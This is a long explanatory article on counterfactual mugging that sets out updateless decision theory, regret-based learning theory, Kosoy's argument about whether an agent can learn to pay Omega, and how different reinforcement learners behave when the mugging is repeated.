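# Learning and paying up in counterfactual mugging

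## Counterfactual mugging, updating and learning

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A reliable predictor asks the agent for a small sum after a coin has landed one way. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid out a large sum, but only to an agent that hands over the small one when asked. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in March 2009 on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and artificial intelligence, and most of the debate since then has taken place in posts and comments there. People disagree about whether to pay and, more recently, about how an agent could ever learn that paying is worth anything.

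### Nesov's problem

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, asks the reader to imagine an agent visited by Omega, a being that predicts decisions reliably and never lies. Omega has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks the agent for $100. It explains that on heads it would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega can predict what the agent would do even in a situation that never happens, so an empty promise to pay earns nothing. Paying the $100 now changes nothing else.

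Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. An agent that knew of the game in advance could precommit, that is, bind itself to a later action. For example, it might sign a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega the $100, which would make paying cheaper than refusing. But this agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. A postscript adds that the coin is deterministic, so even if quantum mechanics describes many parallel worlds, the coin lands tails in nearly all of them, and the agent cannot assume that another copy of it is collecting the prize. Omega will also never come back, so the agent cannot pay now for the sake of a later reward.

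Call each way the coin could have landed, with everything that follows from it, a branch. The agent's two options then look like this:

| | Heads branch | Tails branch | Expected value before the toss | Value once tails is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100. Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but the best choice differs between the two right-hand columns, and the agent has to decide which column to act on.

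Campolo (2020), in *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, draws counterfactual mugging as a tree with the chance event at its root, and points out that the payoff at the end of one branch depends on a choice made in another. In an ordinary tree, each branch's payoff depends only on what the agent does within that branch. The expected value at the root is then a weighted sum of separate terms, which the agent maximises by maximising each term. The best plan at the root is therefore also the best plan at every point the agent reaches. In counterfactual mugging the terms depend on each other, so a plan can be best at the root and still include a step that looks like a plain loss when the time comes to take it.

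The structure does not need a superhuman predictor. In *Embedded Agency*, the AI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they treat as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob has his own incentive to be accurate and reasons well about Alice, but he sits in the next room and cannot see her face. If Alice draws low, she loses nothing by showing the card. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents whatever she draws. So before the deal she would prefer to be a player who hides low cards, but once she holds a low card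 she would prefer to show it.

### Choosing by the prior

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before observing anything, which here is one half each for heads and tails. Updating replaces the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has observed. Branches that the observation rules out drop to zero, and the rest scale up to sum to one, so an agent that sees tails gives tails probability 1 and heads 0. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible observation. An agent can either update and then pick the best action by the updated probabilities, or pick the best policy by the prior and then follow it.

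Updateless decision theory (UDT) takes the latter course. It goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009 and which did not yet use the name. In Dai's post the agent is a program, and the world is a larger program that runs it. The agent considers how the world program would turn out for each output its own program might give. Dai writes counterfactual mugging in this form, with heads and tails swapped. In one run of the world, the agent's program receives Omega's request, and its balance falls by $100 if it outputs the decision to pay. In the other run, Omega's predictor examines the same program and adds $10,000 if it expects payment. Each run has weight one half, and the procedure never sets either weight to zero. The agent pays if paying in the first run makes the predictor sufficiently likely to expect payment in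 the second.

Updateless decision theory is now usually stated more briefly. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, defines the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as estimated by its prior beliefs. The agent finds the policy π with the largest E[U | π], where U is utility and E is the expectation under the prior, and after observing o it does π(o). Comparing whole policies was introduced to fix a problem in Dai's original version, which chose an action for each observation separately. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed and must choose between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice on seeing the other face. An agent that settles each observation separately may take the $10 if its prior leads it to expect that it would take $10 in the other branch. An agent that compares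 whole policies takes the $20, because "take $20 either way" has the highest expected utility.

An updateless agent still uses what it observes, though the name can suggest otherwise. Dai gives the example of an urn holding five red balls and five white ones, from which someone draws without replacement while the agent states the probability of red before each draw. The best policy, judged from before the first draw, is to state the share of red balls among those remaining, which is also what an updating agent would do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, note that conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy. Updateless and updating agents choose differently only where something outside a branch responds to what the agent does inside it.

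UDT's verdict also depends on what the prior contains. One commenter under Nesov's post imagined a box from which No-mega emerges with probability p and Omega otherwise. No-mega pays $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Being a payer is then worth 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars and being a refuser 10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. Nesov replied that the commitment concerns exactly the situation he described, in which Omega is a given. That is a fair reading of the puzzle, but it means that "UDT pays" is short for "UDT pays under a prior in which nothing else important depends on paying".

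The case for paying is that nearly everyone would accept the bargain before the toss, so an agent that refuses on tails acts against a plan it would have endorsed. The wiki entry calls this dynamic inconsistency and attributes it to both standard theories, causal decision theory (which weighs what an action causes) and evidential decision theory (which weighs what an action is evidence for). Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent that selects policies can always adopt the policy of conditioning on everything it sees, whereas an agent that conditions on everything cannot always act as the best policy requires. A commenter under Nesov's post imagines Omega telling you that it would have given you $10,000, but had worked out that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you had been a payer. That visit was as likely as the one in which Omega asks you for money, and being a payer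 means paying when asked.

The case for refusing is that the coin has landed. Paying loses a real $100 and gains nothing, since the only possible reward lies in a branch that the agent knows did not happen. The calculation that yields $4,950 still gives that branch a probability of one half, and it is hard to see why an agent should go on using a probability it knows to be out of date. The agent would have bound itself to pay if it had been asked, but it was not asked, and a promise that would have been worth making does not oblige an agent that never made it. LessWrong's slogan was that rational agents should win, and Nesov ends by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has raised a similar complaint against functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, over a different puzzle in which the agent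 can see a million dollars in a box and the theory treats this fact as irrelevant to the choice.

The two sides disagree about whether an agent should judge a choice by its current probabilities or by those it started with. Neither side has made a mistake in probability, and an argument that assumes one standard will not persuade someone who holds the other.

### What it means to learn

Both cases assume, without explaining how, that the agent knows the coin was fair, that Omega predicts well, and that Omega would have kept its word on heads. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, objected to this way of doing decision theory in a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy wrote that realistic agents "have to learn everything they know", and that a model of the world means little without an account of how an agent could learn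 it. Kosoy doubted that any agent could learn from observation that Omega responds to a counterfactual.

In learning theory, an agent learns by acting in a series of turns and receiving an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 after each action. It knows only that its world belongs to a hypothesis class, a set of possible worlds, and it tries to find out which one it is in. In the standard set-up, each world responds only to what the agent has actually done. Omega also responds to what the agent would do in a situation that did not arise, so the mugging is a policy-dependent environment, which the standard set-up leaves out.

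To score a policy, take its rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and form

(1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where γ is a number below 1 that measures how much the agent cares about later turns. The factor in front turns the sum into a weighted average reward per turn. Regret is how much less an agent gets than the best policy for the true world would have got, or as Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, the expected score of that best policy minus the expected score of the agent's own. A hypothesis class is learnable if one learning rule has average regret tending to zero in every world of the class as γ approaches 1, which is to say as the agent's horizon grows longer. (Strictly, the rule may depend on γ.) The demand that the same rule work everywhere is what gives the definition its force. For any single world there is trivially a policy with no regret, namely the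 best one, but an agent that does not know where it is cannot look it up.

Slot machines give the simplest learnable class, as Matolcsi (2023) explains in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. Each machine pays out at a fixed unknown rate, whatever the agent did earlier. The agent mostly plays the machine with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. If it experiments on a thousand turns out of a million, those turns can lower its average reward by at most a thousandth. A longer horizon makes this loss smaller. The guarantee covers only worlds inside the class, and Matolcsi shows by example that a rule with very low regret throughout its class can behave absurdly in a world just outside it.

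For other classes, no rule can keep regret low in every world. Matolcsi's example has two worlds, and only the first move matters. In one world, playing a first leads to Heaven, where every later turn is as good as possible, and any other first move leads to Hell, where every later turn is as bad as possible. In the other world, a leads to Hell and any other first move leads to Heaven. If Heaven scores 1 and Hell scores 0, a rule that plays a first with probability q has regret, counted from the first move, of 1 − q in the first world and q in the second. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least a half in at least one world, however long the agent lives. The agent learns which world it is in only after the first move, when it can no longer change the outcome.

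A trap is an action with irreversible consequences, like the wrong first move here. Traps make learning by trial unsafe, because a single trial may wipe out everything the agent could gain by learning. In a version from Kosoy's paper, the danger never goes away. In one world, action a pays 1 every turn and a single use of b brings 0 for ever after; in the other, the actions swap roles. No rule can do well in both worlds. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by dividing time into episodes and disregarding mistakes made in earlier ones. Kosoy proposes letting the agent hand risky decisions to an advisor. Matolcsi considers the general problem open and notes that the real world is full of traps, death being the obvious one.

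Traps also show how choosing by the prior can differ from learning. Matolcsi states as a theorem that if a class is countable and learnable, the policy that is best by the prior also learns the class, provided the prior gives every world in it positive probability. An agent with such a prior can start from quite poor guesses, and experience will make up for them. In Heaven and Hell, the agent's choice depends entirely on its prior. An agent that thinks the first world 90 per cent likely will play a, and if it is wrong, nothing it sees afterwards can undo the loss.

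### Three versions of the mugging

Whether experience can help depends on how often the agent meets Omega and whether the coin changes. In Nesov's version, the agent meets Omega once and sees tails, so it has no earlier muggings to learn from.

In the fresh-coin case, the mugging is repeated with a new toss each round. An agent that always pays will see heads in about half the rounds and collect $10,000 each time, so over a long run it gains about $4,950 a round after its payments. An agent that always refuses gains nothing. In Nesov's version, this average is only an expectation under the prior, but here the agent can observe it in its own record.

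In the same-coin case, described by Demski (2024) in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega repeats the mugging every week for ever on the result of one toss. After tails, it asks the agent for $100 each week. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 in every week in which it predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. By the prior, each week of paying is still worth $4,950. Demski assumes that utility is linear in money and that the agent discounts later weeks to keep the totals finite, and on those assumptions UDT pays every time. By the hundredth week the agent has paid $10,000 and received nothing, which is also what would have happened if Omega's promise about heads had been empty. Demski suspects that by then many readers who were happy to pay at first will feel foolish.

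Under UDT, an agent that sees tails should pay, because a policy of paying is worth more under its prior than one of refusing. An agent that learns only from its own experience never sees what paying would have earned if the same coin had landed heads, so it seems unable to learn to pay.

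## The argument that experience cannot teach an agent to pay

Kosoy's doubt about learning how Omega behaves was part of a wider argument she made in the thread under Finnveden's post. She said that writers on decision theory assume an agent can find out what its world is like separately from deciding what to do in it. They give the agent a ready-made model, such as a diagram of causes and effects, and then debate which rule should turn the model into a choice. Kosoy thinks this is confused because, in her view, a model means little without a way to learn it. If a puzzle begins with a reliable predictor, we should ask how the agent learned that it is reliable.

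Chris Leong, another commenter, replied that someone can use a model that separates the two problems without believing that they are separate, just as a formula from calculus gives the volume of a sphere well enough even if space is not infinitely divisible. This defence is fair if an account of the learning could be added later without changing the answer. Kosoy tests whether it could by letting an agent face the same puzzle again and again and asking what it would come to believe. This works in two well-known puzzles, but she thinks it fails in counterfactual mugging.

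### Repeating Newcomb's problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents Newcomb's problem with a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since the choice cannot change what is already in them. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since that choice is good evidence that the box holds the million.

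A reinforcement learner, which tries actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward, can ignore this dispute if it plays often enough. It receives an average of $990,000 when it takes one box and $11,000 when it takes both, so it learns to take one box. According to Kosoy, the agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there. This belief is physically wrong, but it correctly predicts what the agent will see after either choice.

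The result depends on what the predictor predicts. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study a version in which the predictor knows only the agent's probability of choosing each action, and draws its prediction from those probabilities. Taking one box gives a reward of 10 if the prediction was "one box" and 0 otherwise, and taking both gives 5 more in either case. If the agent takes one box 70 per cent of the time, the opaque box is full in 70 per cent of rounds, whichever action the agent takes in a given round, so taking both always looks better by 5. Bell and colleagues prove that if a standard learner that keeps exploring settles on a policy, every action that policy takes must be best given the policy itself. Here that means always taking both boxes, which earns 5 a round, while always taking one would earn 10.

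Kosoy wrote in the thread that it is hard to learn about a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities, for reasons similar to those in counterfactual mugging. She thought a suitably complex hypothesis could capture such a predictor, however. Reinforcement learning solves the ordinary repeated problem because the prediction matches the agent's actual choice, so the agent's record shows the result of each choice.

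An agent can also get Newcomb's problem right without learning anything. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that judges each policy by the worst case its hypotheses allow. With their payoffs, taking one box is best if the predictor is more than 55 per cent accurate, and the agent chose correctly above and below that threshold. But they had given it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, which they note leaves nothing to learn. Kosoy asks how an agent could have obtained that information.

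### Repeating XOR blackmail

Her other example needs a more careful learner. In XOR blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares also describe, an agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and whether the agent would pay if it received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house is free of termites and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay.

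*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a post on LessWrong, puts the chance of termites at 1 per cent. An agent that pays gets the letter only when it has no termites, so it loses $1,000 in 99 per cent of cases and $1 million in the other 1 per cent, an average of $10,990. An agent that refuses gets the letter only when it has termites, and it loses $10,000 on average. Paying has no effect on termites, so refusing is better by $990 a round.

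A learner that records only what happens after each letter will wrongly learn to pay, as evidential decision theory also recommends, because it finds no termites and loses $1,000 whenever it pays, but finds termites and loses $1,000,000 whenever it refuses. Kosoy accepted that classical reinforcement learning guarantees little here, because the environment contains the predictor and is therefore more complex than the agent. Her solution was to give the agent hypotheses that describe only part of what happens.

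Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions over sequences of observations, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. An incomplete model is a credal set, a set of distributions that serves as one hypothesis and can leave some things unspecified. For an observation with two possible values, the set reduces to an interval of probabilities, as *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) points out. For example, a hypothesis could fix the chance of termites at exactly 1 per cent and allow the chance of a letter to be anything from 0 to 1. Kosoy's main theorem is that, under certain conditions, a single forecaster can converge to all the incomplete models in a countable family that fit the data. A learner can therefore learn a partial regularity without modelling everything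 else.

An agent values an incomplete model by the payoff it can guarantee however the unspecified parts turn out. Kosoy compares two such hypotheses, where p is the chance of termites and c their cost. Under Φ1, termites come with probability p whatever the agent does. Φ1 specifies nothing about letters. An agent that refuses to pay can then guarantee an average of −pc a round, or −$10,000 with the figures above. Under Φ2, termites never come if the agent pays. Φ2 fits everything the agent will ever see, but it guarantees only −c, a loss of $1,000,000, because a letter might never arrive and the agent would then have nothing to pay. An agent that learns Φ1 must eventually average at least −pc, which it can do only by refusing. Φ2 guarantees less, so it has no influence on what the agent eventually does.

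Kosoy words Φ1 more strongly than the example allows. She takes the probability of termites to be p whether or not a letter has arrived, but an agent that refuses to pay will find termites after every letter. The rate of termites is still p over all rounds, with and without letters. The argument still works if Φ1 fixes only that overall rate and leaves open how letters depend on termites. A refuser then loses $10,000 a round on average regardless of when letters arrive, while a payer could lose up to $1,000 more.

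### Why the mugging is harder

In both of these puzzles, the better policy also earns more in the agent's own history if the agent compares whole rounds. This is not true of counterfactual mugging when the coin has landed tails. Kosoy claimed that her incomplete models could not express the hypothesis that Omega's behaviour depends on a counterfactual. Separately, she doubted that any agent could learn that hypothesis from observation.

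She later changed her mind about what such hypotheses can express. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she listed counterfactual mugging among the problems that can be solved with infra-Bayesianism, the theory of learning from worst-case hypotheses that she developed with Alexander Appel. But even if an agent can express a hypothesis, it still has difficulty gathering evidence for it when it sees only tails.

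Two worlds, invented here for illustration and not taken from Kosoy's comment, make the argument exact. In W1, Omega plays the game as Nesov described it. In W0, Omega tosses the same fair coin, and on tails it gives the same explanation and asks for the same $100, but it never rewards anyone. The agent's prior gives W1 probability q and W0 probability 1 − q.

Suppose the coin lands tails. The chance of tails is one half in both worlds, so seeing tails favours neither. The agent hears the same request in both. If it pays, it loses $100 in both, and if it refuses, it loses nothing in both. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two worlds give to the observation:

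new odds of W1 to W0 = q/(1 − q) × 1.

The multiplier is 1 for every possible observation and every action, so the agent's probability for W1 stays at q. Other learning rules do no better, because they also rely on observations, which are the same in both worlds.

By the prior, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 in W1, and in W0 it loses $100 half the time. Its expected value is

4,950q − 50(1 − q) = 5,000q − 50,

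which is positive only if q is greater than 1 per cent. An updateless agent that starts at 2 per cent should pay, and one that starts at half a per cent should refuse. Neither will ever see anything after tails that would lead it to change its mind. An agent that updates on tails refuses at any value of q.

An ordinary learner also has gaps in what it knows. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that an agent learning from its own behaviour discovers the value of the actions it takes, but not of those it does not take. It can usually fill this gap by trying the other actions. That does not work after tails, because the missing information concerns another branch, and each available action has the same result in W1 as in W0. In the Heaven and Hell example, the agent found out which world it was in after one move, though too late to use the knowledge, whereas here it never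 finds out.

The agent can learn a good deal about Omega by testing its honesty in other ways, but its relative confidence in possibilities that differ only on heads still depends on its prior. Suppose the agent is at first 99 per cent sure that Omega lies about everything. It splits the remaining 1 per cent equally between an Omega that is always honest and an Omega that is honest about everything except the payment on heads. The promised payment then has a probability of half a per cent, and the agent should refuse. If Omega makes several claims before the toss and the agent confirms them all, the agent can rule out the Omega that lies about everything. The probability rises to 50 per cent, and the agent should now pay. This happens only because the prior gave equal weight to the two Omegas that pass the test. If the prior had favoured the partly honest one by a thousand to one, no number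 of confirmed claims could have raised the probability much above a tenth of a per cent.

### The same coin for many rounds

The same-coin case gives the agent as much experience as it could want. Let Omega toss once and then repeat the game for T rounds, and suppose that after tails the agent pays in a fraction f of them. The fraction is the same in W1 and W0, since the agent sees the same things in both and so behaves in the same way. Before the toss, the agent's expected total in W1 is

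0.5 × 10,000fT − 0.5 × 100fT = 4,950fT.

The best policy in W1 is to pay every time, which earns 4,950T in expectation, so the agent's expected regret is 4,950(1 − f)T. In W0 the best policy loses nothing and the agent expects to lose 50fT, so its expected regret is 50fT. Keeping regret low would require the agent to pay nearly always in W1 and refuse nearly always in W0. Both regrets grow in proportion to T, so average regret does not shrink as the agent's life gets longer, and a class that contains both worlds is not learnable. The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by paying in 99 per cent of rounds, which gives an expected regret of $49.50 a round in either world. With discounting, f becomes the discounted share of rounds in which the agent pays, and the conclusion still holds.

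Learning theorists know this pattern from partial-monitoring games. In each round, a learner picks an action while an opponent picks an outcome, and the learner receives a signal that may reveal little about the outcome or its own loss. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) sorts almost all games with two outcomes into four classes by how fast the smallest achievable worst-case regret grows. Apple tasting is in one of the easier classes. In this game, an orchard must decide whether to sell or taste each apple. It loses one unit if it sells a rotten apple or tastes a sound one, which it can then no longer sell. Tasting reveals whether the apple was rotten, so the orchard can learn from an occasional taste. Its regret grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round tends to zero.

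Antos and colleagues call a game hopeless if each of two or more actions could be the best one and no action reveals anything about the outcome. Regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the learner does. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the classification to a wider family of games, and regret grows at the same rate in the hopeless ones. The mugging after tails is hopeless in this sense if the two worlds are the outcomes and regret counts both branches. Paying is best in W1 and refusing is best in W0, and neither reveals which world the agent is in.

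### Which regret to count

Unlike an orchard that sells a rotten apple, which loses something even if it never finds out, an agent that refuses Omega after tails loses nothing in the branch it is in. Its regret of $4,950 a round in W1 is an average over two branches. The rewards it would miss on heads add $5,000 to that average, and the $100 it keeps on tails subtracts $50.

Regret compares expected scores, and whether the expectation includes the coin is open to choice. If the toss is a chance event inside the world, the expectation covers heads and tails. If only the actual branch counts, the agent's $100 payments are the only thing that varies. The table gives average regret per round in the same-coin case, where the coin has in fact landed tails:

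| Share of rounds in which the agent pays | W1, both branches | W0, both branches | W1 or W0, tails branch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,950 | $0 | $0 |
| 99 per cent | $49.50 | $49.50 | $99 |
| All | $0 | $50 | $100 |

In the last column, refusing has no regret in either world, so an agent that always refuses does as well as possible without knowing whether it is in W1 or W0. In the terms used by Antos and colleagues, the game has gone from hopeless to trivial, the class in which one action is best whatever the outcome. The agent has nothing to learn, so never learning to pay is not a failure.

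Kosoy and Demski had a similar disagreement in the 2019 thread, over a version of Newcomb's problem. They imagined a slow predictor that learns from the agent's past choices, and an agent that cares much more about the present round than about later ones. Kosoy thought this agent should take both boxes, because it prefers the immediate gain. Demski answered that the agent can still imagine the strategy of taking one box and "can have regret with respect to it", and that a proper definition of this regret would allow a learner to take one box. He then supposed the predictor was likely to be right even in the first round. Kosoy asked how the agent would know that. She suggested it might have met many predictors one after another, but then it would have learned to take one box in the ordinary way. The mugging after tails raises both Demski's question of what standard a learner should meet and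 Kosoy's question of what evidence it could have, since an agent judged by its results on heads has no evidence about those results.

### What the argument needs

The derivation relies on three premises, and replies to it can reject any of them.

- The agent has only its own experience to go on. If it could watch Omega visit other people, it would see some of them get heads, and W1 and W0 would predict different things. A prior that already favoured W1 for good reason would also help, but then someone would have to explain where that prior came from.
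- All of that experience lies in the tails branch. An agent that faces a fresh coin each round escapes the derivation, because it also sees heads. Kosoy's own suggestion, to let the agent precommit, likewise works by making Omega's behaviour something the agent can check.
- Success is judged across both branches. Without this premise refusing is simply correct, and the agent's inability to learn to pay does it no harm.

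Whether the argument is troubling depends on its last premise. Someone who thinks that an agent should refuse after tails can accept the whole derivation without difficulty. Someone who thinks that the agent should pay is already giving weight to the heads branch, and must explain either where the agent's confidence in W1 comes from or why it need not come from experience.

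## What an agent can learn when the mugging is repeated

In the fresh-coin case, Omega tosses the coin again before every round, so the agent no longer sees only tails. When the coin lands heads, which happens in about half the rounds, Omega asks for nothing and either gives the agent $10,000 or does not. The agent can therefore learn from experience whether it is in W1, where Omega keeps its promise, or W0, where Omega never rewards anyone.

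### Testing Omega

An agent that knows it is in one of these two worlds can pay whenever Omega asks until the first heads. If it then receives $10,000, it is in W1 and should keep paying. If it receives nothing, it is in W0 and should refuse from then on. This plan has no regret in W1. In W0 the agent loses $100 for each tails before the first heads. On average there is one such tails, so its total expected regret is $100, however many rounds follow, and its average regret per round tends to zero. The class is therefore learnable with a fresh toss each round, although it was unlearnable with a single toss. The chance that the agent has seen no heads after m rounds is 2^−m, which is about one in a thousand for ten rounds and one in a million for twenty.

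A third world, also invented for illustration, shows why the agent should try refusing as well. In W2, Omega gives $10,000 on heads to everybody, payers and refusers alike. An agent that always pays can't tell W2 from W1, and in W2 it wastes an average of $50 a round. To tell them apart, it has to refuse for a while and see whether the money stops. So it should try each policy for a block of rounds and compare the results. In W1, ten rounds of refusing forgo $49,500 on average. The agent loses this only once, and over a million rounds it comes to about five cents a round. After the test, the agent pays every time and earns an average of $4,950 a round.

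### A learner that moves the wrong way

Many reinforcement learners adjust their policy a little after each action, according to the reward that followed, instead of comparing policies in blocks. Whether such a learner learns to pay depends on how it assigns credit, as the following example with Nesov's payoffs shows.

Let the agent pay with probability p whenever Omega asks. Omega knows p, and on heads it hands over the $10,000 with probability p. The expected value of a round is

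V(p) = ½ × 10,000p − ½ × 100p = 4,950p.

The slope of V is +4,950 at every p, so an agent that kept adjusting p to increase V would end up always paying.

Policy-gradient methods, a standard family of learning algorithms, estimate this slope from the agent's own play. For each action they multiply the reward that followed by the relative rate at which the action's probability changes with p. This rate is 1/p for paying and −1/(1 − p) for refusing. In a tails round the agent pays with probability p and loses $100, or refuses with probability 1 − p and loses nothing. A heads round contains no action and contributes zero. The average estimate is therefore

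½ × [p × (1/p) × (−100) + (1 − p) × (−1/(1 − p)) × 0] = −50.

The learner lowers p, its probability of paying, step by step until it always refuses. If it starts at p = ½, its average income falls from $2,475 a round to nothing, even though each step appears to save it money.

Crediting each action with all later rewards, instead of only the immediate one, makes no difference here. If the later rewards average K whichever answer the agent gives, they add K × [p × (1/p) − (1 − p)/(1 − p)] to the bracket, which is zero. The heads money cancels out of the average estimate whether or not the method subtracts a baseline (the reward it expected anyway). The baseline affects only the noise. So training in this example would not favour policies that meet friendlier environments, which a reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog suggests might happen when the method does not subtract a baseline.

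The missing part of the slope is ½ × 10,000 = 5,000, the rate at which the expected payment from heads rises with p. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the general formula for settings where an agent's policy changes its environment. The formula adds two terms to the usual one, a reward term for the policy's effect on rewards and a transition term for its effect on how the environment moves from state to state. In the mugging, the transition term is zero because the agent's policy does not affect the coin. The usual term is −50 and the reward term is 5,000, which gives the true slope of 4,950. But to use the formula, an agent has to work out how the reward on heads varies with p, which is the fact about Omega it was trying to learn.

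The estimate of −50 is correct for the action of paying, but the agent's earnings depend on its policy. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an agent that explores for itself learns the causal effects of its actions, because no hidden factor influences both its exploratory choices and its rewards. Once Omega has asked, the only effect of paying is to lose $100.

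Bell and colleagues give an everyday example of the same gap. In their example, a self-driving car chooses each morning, at random, between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style it is using that day, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving will probably do better in this trial. Once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they are careful, other drivers cut them off and refuse them right of way. Journeys then take longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Like the −50, the daily trial measures the effect of an action while everyone else's expectations stay fixed.

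Their theorem about learners that keep exploring and favour the action with the best record applies to the mugging too. Refusing beats paying by $100 whatever the policy, so such a learner can settle only on always refusing. A learner that stops exploring can settle on either always refusing or always paying. But it would settle on always paying only by luck, for example because it started out convinced that refusing was worse than losing $100 and never checked.

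In other predictor problems, a learner of this kind may never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues discuss Death in Damascus, in which an agent must choose between two cities and Death goes to the one where he predicts the agent will be. The best policy is to choose at random with equal chances. A learner that almost always takes the action with the best record cannot follow that policy, so it cannot converge. The mugging is simpler because the learner does converge, though on the worse policy.

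### Two kinds of Omega

An Omega that extrapolates from past behaviour would be much easier to learn about. Suppose Omega pays $10,000 on heads if the agent paid the last time it was asked. On average, one heads round follows each payment before the next request, so paying $100 now brings in $10,000 later. The agent gains $9,900 per request, or $4,950 per round, because half the rounds contain a request. It sees the money arrive after it pays and stop after it refuses. Ordinary reinforcement learning is enough if the learner credits an action with later rewards and keeps track of its last answer. Even an impatient agent gains by paying, as long as it values a dollar in the next round at more than about 2 cents now.

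Unlike the Omega in Nesov's problem, this one responds only to what the agent did, not to what the agent would have done. Paying therefore earns the agent a good reputation, a motive Nesov excluded by stipulating that Omega will not come back. An agent that learns to pay the extrapolating Omega has learned to look after its reputation, which an agent that updates would do too.

Kosoy made a similar distinction for Newcomb's problem in the 2019 thread. She expected an agent to learn to take one box against a predictor that learns from its past choices, and to take both against one that analyses its source code and ignores its choices. She also remarked that it is hard to discover by experience that a predictor responds to the agent's probabilities, and this applies to the Omega that reads p. While p stays fixed, the heads money looks like a lottery with a winning chance of p, and no single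 round shows that this chance depends on the agent. To find out, the agent has to vary p and compare its average payoffs. The average is $990 a round higher at p = 0.6 than at p = 0.4, but the result of a single round has a standard deviation of more than $4,000, so the agent needs about 150 rounds at each setting before the difference is twice its standard error. An agent that tries always paying and always refusing finds out much faster than one that changes p gradually, because the first heads round under each policy shows whether the money comes.

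In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that foresees the agent's actual choice removes this difficulty. Another suggestion under the Redwood Research post has the same effect. If two copies of an agent share their random numbers, they always act alike, so neither would learn to exploit the other. In counterfactual mugging, however, the agent makes no choice on a heads round, so Omega's prediction has no actual choice to match.

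Researchers have also built environments where rewards depend on what the agent would have done in a different situation. In one from *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the environment simulates the agent to find what it would do if all its past rewards had been zero. The agent gets +1 if its real action is the same and −1 if it differs. This seems close to paradox, because an agent that guesses this rule and ignores its rewards only as long as they confirm the guess is still relying on them. The fresh-coin mugging avoids this problem because Omega predicts what the agent would do if one toss had landed differently and its earlier record were the same. The agent can then pay because its record shows that paying has worked, and Omega will still predict that it pays.

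The table shows where each kind of learner ends up in W1.

| How the agent learns | Omega extrapolates from past answers | Omega reads the present policy |
|---|---|---|
| Credits an action with the immediate reward only | Refuses | Refuses |
| Credits an action with everything that follows | Pays | Refuses |
| Holds each policy for a block and compares averages | Pays | Pays |

### Comparing whole policies

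Research on online learning, where an algorithm must do well round by round against an opponent, contains an idea closely related to the bottom row. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that the usual definition of regret stops making sense when the opponent reacts to the player. It compares the player's loss with the loss from a different action in each round, while holding the opponent's reactions to the original actions fixed. They point out that this could never happen, because the opponent would have reacted to the different actions. They propose "policy regret", which compares the player's loss with what it would have been if the player had followed a different sequence of actions and the opponent had reacted to that sequence.

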